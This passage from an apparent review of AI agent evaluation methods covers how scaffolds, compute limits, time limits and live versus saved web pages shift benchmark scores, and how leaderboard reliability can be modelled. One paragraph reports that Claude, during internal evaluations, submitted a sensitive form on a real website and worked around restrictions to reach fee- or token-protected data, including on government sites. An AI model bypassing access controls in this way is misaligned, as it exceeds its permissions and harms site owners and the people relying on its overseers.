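Equal flip rates don't prove that scaffolds are interchangeable, because the flips from a swap could all favour one scaffold while those from a rerun go in both directions. Liu and Han therefore checked whether a scaffold that won a task in the first run won it again in the second. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which two scaffolds disagreed on a task in both runs. The same scaffold won both times in five, and the winner changed in seven. Chance would produce a similar split, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

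One comparison shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the large set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have suggested a scaffold effect if it had been the only run. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

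### The smallest difference each task set can detect

To compare two scaffolds on the same tasks, Liu and Han used McNemar's exact test, which counts only the tasks on which the two agents disagree and treats each disagreement as a coin flip. If agent A alone solves $b$ tasks, agent B alone solves $c$, and neither is really better, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

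or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three scaffolds completed 391 tasks of the large set. Claude Code alone solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent alone solved three that Claude Code failed. This gives Claude Code a lead of two points and a $p$ of 0.057, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

On the hard set, two runs typically disagree on about six tasks. If the same scaffold solves all six, $p$ is 0.03, but if it solves only five, $p$ is 0.22. A true difference of 13 points would therefore be significant only about half the time. At this rate of disagreement, no difference of any size on 45 tasks would be significant in as many as four out of five experiments. On the large set, a difference of about five points would be significant that often.

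A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one, so Liu and Han also calculated how big a difference the results for the large set still allow. In eight of the twelve comparisons for single models, the 90% interval lies within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For these models and repairs, Claude Code's extra tools and instructions added at most about one point on average.

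The strongest models solve so many of these tasks that the scaffold can make little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 358 of its 391 tasks in all three scaffolds and failed another 15 in all three, so only 18 tasks could separate the scaffolds. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the slightly older Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold could still matter for such models on harder tasks.

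### Two exceptions

On the large set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the tasks in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lower score is probably due to a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. When a reply hits its limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended with a reply cut off this way, and 33 of them failed.

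Liu and Han tried two remedies for the cut-offs. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. On 41 tasks that OpenCode had previously lost to the limit, adding Claude Code's request to continue raised the success rate from 58.5% to 63.4%. Neither increase was statistically significant. Since the unmodified OpenCode solved more than half of the 41 tasks when it tried them again, the cut-offs seem to affect different tasks in each run, which makes a remedy hard to test on the tasks that failed the first time.

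Liu and Han call this the best-measured of their scaffold effects, but each of the three success rates comes from a single run. An earlier set-up of OpenCode, without its search program, also trailed the other two scaffolds, by 6 and 7 points, which provides some confirmation.

The other exception is OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set. The lead appeared in both runs, but it is the largest of 21 differences, and the largest of many differences is usually partly due to chance. On the large set, OpenCode's lead with the same model was less than two points.

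### Differences in cost

Costs differed more clearly between scaffolds than success rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, a trial in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

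The cost depends on how much standing text the scaffold sends with every request, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The standing text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Even so, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each step. A buyer therefore can't tell which scaffold will be cheapest from the length of the standing text alone.

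More work on a scaffold doesn't necessarily improve an agent's performance. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled across the releases without a significant gain in score.

### Why some gaps are large and others small

Liu and Han compared three mature products on the kind of work they were built for. The largest gaps usually involve a scaffold poorly suited to the task or the model. The HAL Generalist Agent had to work on every benchmark on the leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their minimal scaffold weak. But a specialised scaffold isn't always better. Claude Code, a general coding product, beat the scaffold the Princeton team wrote for CORE-Bench.

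*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, also tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Claude Code did no better than METR's simplest scaffold, a plain loop of actions and results, beating it in 50.7% of resampled datasets. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Claude Code therefore doesn't double Opus 4.5's ability in general, and its large lead over CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench is probably due as much to CORE-Agent's weaknesses as to Claude Code's strengths.

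A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can make the scaffold look worse than it is. In one experiment that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them. Without this correction, METR would have underestimated the commercial scaffolds.

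Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the untuned models' scores varied far less. But a developer's own scaffold is not always the best for its models. On the 274 tasks in Yao and colleagues' main comparison, OpenAI's Codex was the highest-scoring scaffold for both DeepSeek models but for none of the three OpenAI models. On 26 further tasks involving images or other non-text material, it scored highest with two of the three OpenAI models.

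Finally, whether the gap between scaffolds looks large depends on what it is compared with. In *Agents' Last Exam*, another benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found more variation across scaffolds than across models because their models were nearly equal. Estimating how much of the variation comes from the scaffold and how much from the language model requires a statistical model of many agents at once.

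### Assigning failures to the model or the scaffold

Some large gaps have causes other than chance and poor adapters. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks and repeated every trial four times. With some additional agents and conditions, they collected 52,168 trajectories. The table shows average scores for two of the scaffolds on 45 SWE-bench repairs, LOCA-Bench and ClawMark. LOCA-Bench tests planning with very long contexts, and ClawMark simulates office work over several days and includes images.

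| Model | SWE-bench: OpenCode | SWE-bench: Codex | LOCA-Bench: OpenCode | LOCA-Bench: Codex | ClawMark: OpenCode | ClawMark: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 50.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 87.0 | 69.6 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 54.0 | 70.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 | 63.6 | 61.2 |

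On the software repair tasks, MiniMax M3 is 31 points ahead of DeepSeek in OpenCode and 6 points behind it in Codex. On LOCA-Bench, Codex leads with all four models, by 15 to 66 points. Liu and Han found no scaffold that led across models, but they tested mostly software repair and did not include Codex. A scaffold can apparently lead consistently on tasks that depend heavily on the scaffold's handling of context.

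The researchers recorded whether each trial ended normally and whether it produced output the grader could score. This separates three kinds of failure: the agent stops abnormally, for example by running out of time; it finishes without scorable output; or it finishes with scorable output that is wrong. DeepAgents, one of the four scaffolds, had nearly ten times as many failures from abnormal stops as from unscorable output, which suggests examining its tool interface and error recovery first.

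Knowing where a trial failed doesn't always explain why. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 scored only 12.0 in Codex, where it finished every trial properly, but 70.4 in OpenCode, where it finished 88% of them. The researchers suspected that the model was announcing actions without carrying them out. They found this in 40.5% of trials in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored about 12, but in only 6.8% in Codex. This fault can't explain the low scores, because the affected trials in both scaffolds scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

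Kimi does poorly on ClawMark in Codex, but it does well in OpenCode, and Qwen does well in Codex. Replacing either the model or the scaffold therefore removes most of the failure, so the question of whether Kimi or Codex is to blame may have no answer. *When Agents Fail* accordingly recommends evaluating combinations of model and scaffold, though developers who have to repair a combination still need to know which part to change.

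### Changing one part of a scaffold at a time

Swapping the whole scaffold can't show which part caused a change in score, because the swap changes the instructions, tools, history and stopping rules together. If two scaffolds score the same, their parts may not matter, or helpful and harmful parts may cancel out. The result also applies only to the versions tested, and popular coding scaffolds are updated more than twice a day.

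Liu and Han changed Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. Without the editing tools, without the command line, or with a release from a year earlier, the agent solved 34 to 37 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in unmodified runs. None of the missing parts seems essential to this model on these tasks, perhaps because the model can edit files through the command line or work without running anything. The old release cost less than half as much per trial, mainly because it left extended reasoning off by default.

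Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, changed the parts of one scaffold separately. Four models served customers of a simulated bank in 156 cases, under rules paraphrased from European law. A case counts as correct if the agent neither breaks a rule nor refuses something it should have done. The table shows the average for the four models and the results for the two that varied most.

| Scaffold | All four models (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.8-flash-next (%) |
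|---|---|---|---|
| Tool loop with the bank's manual in the prompt | 88.8 | 84.6 | 89.7 |
| Same, but the manual is available only through search | 87.3 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| Same as the first, with a long customer history | 88.5 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| Same as the first, with a second copy of the model reviewing each action | 92.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Fixed workflow that looks up the facts in advance | 90.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 |

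The averages are close, but the models' ranking changes with the scaffold. The Qwen model came first of the four with a reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied for first with search and came last in the plain loop. These changes are uncertain because each model ran only once with each scaffold, and the test of whether scaffolds affected the models differently gave $p = 0.07$.

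The separate changes give clues about causes. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search returned no relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% when it returned one. Adding the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals, but required about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan, where agents handled two thirds of the cases correctly with or without it. It was the same model as the agent and probably made the same mistakes in counting days.

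*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed one instruction in a scaffold built on Codex to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulties. A script then prompted the agent to continue, without giving advice about the task. This raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort setting, but made little difference on Terminal-Bench.

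The agent still scored lower than one in a scaffold designed for these games. Rodionov then made the script restart lost games, which the agent had previously needed to do itself. This closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap, although the agent already had the restart rule. The improvements came with higher token use, so they may reflect extra computation as well as better procedure.

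## Experiments that change the machine, the limits or the live data

An agent's score can change because its computer has more memory, its time limit is longer or a website has changed since the last run, even if the prompt, model and scaffold stay the same.

### More memory and processing power

When Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, the company ran the benchmark at six levels of memory and processor capacity, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The levels ranged from giving each container exactly what the benchmark specifies for its task to setting no cap.

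The software that runs containers has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves in advance, and the kill limit is the amount at which it shuts the container down. Suppose a task specifies 4 GB and both settings are 4 GB. If a container usually needs 3 GB but briefly needs 4.2 GB while installing a package, the software shuts it down and the trial fails. With the same guarantee and a kill limit of 12 GB, the container keeps running.

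| Resources | Infrastructure errors (%) | Success compared with the strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8 | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1 | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5 | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the specification, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. This hardly raised the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost four. Prevented crashes would explain less than half of that rise even if every trial saved from a crash had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents using methods that need more resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

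The boundary at three times the specification is less certain than this account suggests. If success rose six points in total and almost four of them came above the boundary, about two came below it. The p-value of 0.40 means only that chance could explain those two points. The effect had the same direction in other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other developers.

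The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 repair tasks ten times each at several memory levels, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. If reruns varied as much as they typically did in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, this difference would have a standard error of about one point. Chance could therefore explain it, but that is less likely because success rose steadily with each increase in memory.

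Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification meets this condition. Like Harbor's parity test, though, the condition is easier to meet when the measurements are noisy.

Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below three points unless the agents ran with matching, documented resources. This advice is too lenient for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a single run has a standard error of about five points. A three-point lead would be inconclusive even on identical machines.

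Scores may also differ between runs on identical machines. Anthropic noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because model providers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic hasn't measured this effect, but suggests spreading runs over several days.

### Recalibrating Terminal-Bench

In August 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose settings high enough not to affect the scores. Agents now hit fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output length limit.

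Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time on some tasks even with eight hours for each. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It also had trouble staying within its output limit. The maintainers had not turned on the setting that allows outputs of 128,000 tokens, so some of its failures may be due to the configuration.

The maintainers' aim differs slightly from Anthropic's. Under a kill limit of three times the specification, agents still have some reason to use resources sparingly, since agents without a cap scored almost four points higher. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes most of this pressure, at least for time, so an agent that takes seven hours can score as well as one that takes ten minutes. Buyers who care about speed need to look at the time used as well as the score.

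The version number shows evaluators what they have to redo. The first digit changes when the agent's environment changes, including its resources, and evaluators then have to rerun their trials. The second changes when only the grader is different, and they can regrade stored trials. After a change in the third, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 also dropped eight tasks and repaired 19, so comparing an agent's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 doesn't measure the effect of the new resources.

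### Limits on time, steps and tokens

Changing the time limit can reverse the order of two models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means reaching an estimate of the best attainable result. Six models also attempted the tasks with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time.

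GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when the models had an eighth of the full time or less. The two were level with a quarter of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 54.6% to 44.2% with the full time. Which model did better on these tasks therefore depended on the time limit, and a benchmark that used only one limit would have hidden this.

A time limit can affect the score even if no agent reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the aircraft design. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, although no trial in either group ran out of time and 38 of the 48 eight-hour trials finished within four hours. The other ten ran longer, which may account for part of the gain. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. GLM-5.3's working time and score were the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

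Conversely, agents can hit a limit often without it lowering their scores much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, but a much larger allowance barely improved its success rate. Changing the limit and comparing the scores is therefore a better way to judge whether the limit matters than counting the trials that end at it.

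*WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual agents, tested step limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 increased the best model's score from 38.4% to 47.1%. Raising it from 30 to 50 added less than two points for each of the six models, and the models ranked in the same order at every limit.

The effect of a time limit also depends on the machine. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that running tools took 54% to 73% of an agent's time for every model tested. On a slower processor, an agent therefore gets less done in the same number of hours. Step and token limits avoid this problem, but they disadvantage agents that work in many small steps or write long replies.

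### One configuration for seven benchmarks

Most benchmarks come with their own scaffold and limits, so a model's scores on two benchmarks can differ for reasons unrelated to the tasks. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) converted seven benchmarks to a single configuration but kept the original instructions and success criteria. Every model used the same scaffold at temperature zero, with a limit of 20 steps and a separate copy of the environment for each task. They ran 15 models in more than 400,000 trials and compared some of the results with scores published for the original benchmarks.

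| Benchmark and domain | Model | Published score (%) | UniACE score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, databases | Llama 2 70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| *τ-bench*, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| *τ-bench*, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

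Of the 46 scores with a published counterpart, 24 were higher than published and 22 were lower. The scores cover two models in each of 23 domains, and the models' order reversed in six domains, sometimes by a small margin.

The trajectories suggest some causes. In its database tasks, AgentBench originally required models to write their actions as text in a set format, and GPT-3.5 Turbo often got the format wrong. The new scaffold uses structured tool calls, which prevented many of these errors. In a web-search task, the original scaffold's instructions offered "I do not know" as a possible answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it after three steps. With the new scaffold, which accepts an answer only through a special tool, the same model kept searching and found the correct answer in five steps.

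The new rankings aren't necessarily more accurate than the old ones. On the retail tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4o by 27 points and the much newer Gemini 3 Flash by 31. These gaps seem more likely to come from a fault in how the new scaffold handles the conversations than from a real advantage of the oldest model. A parity experiment like Harbor's might have revealed such a fault. Also, the published scores come from other teams' runs, so the scaffold may not be the only difference between the old and new results.

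A common step limit doesn't affect all models equally either. Running out of steps accounted for 32.4% of the recorded causes of failure for GPT-5 mini. Yet the average DeepSeek-V3.2 trial on the telecom tasks took 34.6 steps, although the stated maximum was 20. Perhaps the count restarts with each message from the simulated customer. Another team would need to know whether it does to reproduce the result.

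A scaffold that executes tool calls more reliably can also make a model look less safe. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's interactions graded safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0% with such a scaffold. Zhu and colleagues suspect that formatting errors had prevented some of the harmful actions in the original benchmark.

### Live websites and saved pages

The researchers ran two benchmarks that require web research both on the live web and with a fixed collection of saved pages.

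| Benchmark | Model | Published (%) | Live web (%) | Saved pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL, web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

All four models scored higher with saved pages than with live ones, but the gains varied widely. Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 to 19.5 points, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 to 35.0. The choice between live and saved pages can therefore change the gaps between models as well as their scores.

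One task is to name the richest person, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The country is China and the expected answer is Zhang Yiming. On the live web, the agent found Zhong Shanshan's name in a search result, gave that answer and failed. When the search results had no text previews, the agent tried to open several Forbes pages, but the site blocked it. At the step limit, it answered Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate named in an article it could open. With saved pages, it received a short extract about Zhang and answered correctly.

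The saved pages make the task easier as well as more stable. The researchers collected them from the benchmark's own reference sources and checked them by hand, so the agent searches a small collection chosen to contain the answer. They also removed irrelevant text. The extract about Zhang has 176 characters, while a Wikipedia page that the agent opened on the live web for the same question had about 13,000, much of it menus. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that the gap between results on live and saved pages doesn't measure the effect of changes to the web. Running the same agent on the live web on several dates would measure it more directly.

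Saved evidence can also be weak. The agent got full marks with an extract showing that Zhang had moved up to second place on a wealth ranking, which doesn't establish that Zhang was the richest person in China.

Saved pages are usually better for comparing models, because every agent has access to the same evidence and another team can repeat the test a year later. But a company choosing a research agent also needs to know how well it handles blocked pages, outdated search results and clutter, and hand-picked extracts remove all of these. As a compromise, Cole and colleagues let agents in *OWE-Bench* search a snapshot of the web dated 1 October 2026. This fixes the content but still requires agents to find the relevant pages themselves. It doesn't control for information a model learned in training. Access to search made no measurable difference to scores on the benchmark's engineering tasks,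 so freezing the web probably did little to reduce their realism, but it could matter much more on a benchmark of web research.

Saved pages aren't enough if the agent has to post a comment or submit a form. Such tasks need a working copy of the site, like those in WebArena, or the real site, where a mistake can affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Without live access, these evaluations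 can't measure how Claude handles a changing web, and their scores on web tasks aren't directly comparable with earlier scores from live sites.

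## Statistical models of whole leaderboards

Swapping scaffolds compares only a few agents at a time, whereas a statistical model can use all the results on a leaderboard, which may cover dozens of agents and many tasks. The statistical model estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from language models, scaffolds, tasks and combinations of these. Evaluators can use these estimates to work out whether adding tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks would most improve the reliability of a ranking.

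### Average effects and interactions

In this invented example, two models attempt the same benchmark in two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold X (%) | Scaffold Y (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 42 | 51 |
| Model B | 45 | 61 | 53 |
| Average | 52.5 | 51.5 | 52 |

On average, scaffold X scores one point higher than Y, and model B scores two points higher than A. From these averages, model A should score 51.5% in scaffold X (the overall average of 52, minus 1 for the model, plus 0.5 for the scaffold). It actually scores 60%. The extra 8.5 points are the interaction, meaning how well this model suits this scaffold. If we square each effect and sum over the four scores, we get 1 for the scaffolds, 4 for the models and 289 for the interaction, which is 98% of the total.

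A small average scaffold effect can therefore hide large changes for individual models. Here, changing the scaffold moves each model's score by 16 or 18 points, but in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancel. A milder version occurs on Harbor-Index, where the nine models that Shi and colleagues tested scored on average only 1.2 points higher in a scaffold from a model developer than in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 gained 8.5 points, while Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 each lost 2.4 points, which is two tasks.

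*MedicalHarness* applies the same calculation to every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds, with each combination run three times on 107 tasks. The repeated runs add a fourth part, the variation between reruns.

| Share of variation (%), by kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Search in long patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
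| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser tasks | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The scaffold and the interaction together account for about a quarter of the variation, but some of the interaction share is probably chance. The average of three runs still varies by chance, and this variation can be mistaken for a good or bad fit between a model and a scaffold. In a grid of this size, chance alone would produce an interaction share about a third as large as the rerun share. For the clinical data workflows, chance would account for 12.7 percentage points of the 14.1% interaction share, which leaves hardly any evidence of a real interaction. For the patient histories, it would account for only 4.1 points of the 14.4%.

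The shares also depend on which models are in the grid. For the patient histories, the variance from changing the scaffold is 0.64 times the variance from changing the model when all five models are included, but 1.45 times with only the three that the study treats as its main ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues on software repairs, which used three nearly equal models, the ratio was 7.8.

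### Mixed models

Most leaderboards have gaps because nobody ran every model in every scaffold. Statisticians often handle incomplete data with a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a separate estimate for each item, such as each language model. A random effect treats the items, such as tasks, as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

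In AI 800-3, NIST used mixed models to estimate generalised accuracy, the expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, describes results for 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question varied more on logical fallacies than on data tables, where they tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time.

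For such static benchmarks, separating the variation within questions from the variation between them may be enough. An agent's score also varies with its scaffold, tools and environment, and NIST's examples don't show how large these effects are or how well a mixed model would estimate them. Evaluators who apply the method to agents have to add terms for these factors and collect data in which they vary.

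Shi and colleagues added a term for the scaffold. They fitted a mixed model to the average scores of 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 54 benchmarks:

$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}(i)} + \beta_{\text{scaffold}(i)} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ on benchmark $j$, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, the next two terms are the fixed effects of the agent's model and scaffold, $u_j$ is the random effect of the benchmark's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The eight models spanned 45.1 points, from GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the four scaffolds spanned 8.7 points, from Terminus-2 to Codex. The range for models was 5.2 times that for scaffolds, and the researchers concluded that the choice of model matters more.

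That conclusion holds for a set of models that differ as much as these do. Among the three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the range is 10.6 points, only slightly more than the range for scaffolds. A buyer choosing between leading models therefore can't infer from the ratio of 5.2 that the scaffold matters little.

The equation also has no interaction term, and the data could not have supported a full one because every scaffold except Terminus-2 ran only models from the company that built it. The 8.7-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2 therefore describes GPT models only. Claude models scored 4.2 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, and Gemini models scored 0.5 points higher in Gemini CLI. Codex may be the best of the three products, or GPT models may work poorly in Terminus-2, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Roughly one point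 of the gap comes from ResearchCodeBench, where Terminus-2 seems to have been incompatible with the converted benchmark.

### Generalizability theory

A ranking's reliability depends on what it is supposed to rank. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to deal with this problem in human testing. Suppose several teachers mark essays. A teacher who is strict with everyone lowers all the marks but leaves the order of the students unchanged. A teacher who likes one student's style changes the order, and the remedy is to add teachers, since having the same teacher mark twice as many essays doesn't help.

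Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards, with models in the place of students and scaffolds in the place of teachers. They define the reliability of a model ranking as the share of the variation in observed results that reflects lasting differences between models. For a benchmark with $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, in slightly simplified notation, it is

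$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T\, n_S}}$$

The table explains each variance and gives it an invented value, for a benchmark with 50 tasks and two scaffolds.

| Term | Source of variation | Value | Contribution to the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2_M$ | Some models are better across tasks and scaffolds | 1 | 1 |
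| $\sigma^2_{MT}$ | Some models are especially good or bad at particular tasks | 2 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| $\sigma^2_{MS}$ | Some models suit particular scaffolds | 0.5 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
| $\sigma^2_e$ | Chance in single trials, and effects specific to one model, scaffold and task | 3.29 | 3.29/100 = 0.03 |

The reliability is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. The formula has no term for scaffolds that are better with every model or for tasks that are hard for every model, because neither changes the order of the models.

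The variances are in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suit pass-or-fail results better than percentages do. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, and 88% about 2. The 3.29 is $\pi^2/3$, the chance variance of a single trial on this scale under the standard model for pass-or-fail data.

A reliability of $R = 0.76$ is easier to interpret when converted to the probability that two randomly chosen models appear in the right order. If abilities and errors are both normally distributed, this probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{R}$, or about 0.84.

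| Design | Reliability | Pairs of models in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 0.62 | 79 |
| 50 tasks, two scaffolds | 0.76 | 84 |
| Unlimited tasks, two scaffolds | 0.80 | 85 |
| 50 tasks, five scaffolds | 0.87 | 88 |
| Unlimited tasks, five scaffolds | 0.91 | 90 |

With two scaffolds, adding tasks cannot raise the reliability above 0.80, because the 0.25 from the fit between models and scaffolds remains. With five scaffolds, the maximum is 0.91. Going from two scaffolds to five with the original 50 tasks raises reliability more than adding any number of tasks while keeping two scaffolds.

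The same results can rank agents much more reliably than models. Someone choosing a finished product benefits from a good fit between model and scaffold, and from a scaffold that is better with every model, so both count as signal instead of error. Suppose the variance between scaffolds is 0.5 and the variance from scaffolds suiting particular tasks is 2. The signal is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the error is (2 + 2 + 3.29)/50 = 0.15, which gives a reliability of 0.93 for agents.

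### Results for agents and for models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the trials come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks are those with at least three tasks in Harbor-Index. They have too few tasks there to analyse individually, so the table covers only the first nine.

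| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | Same, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| *τ-bench*, airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
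| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

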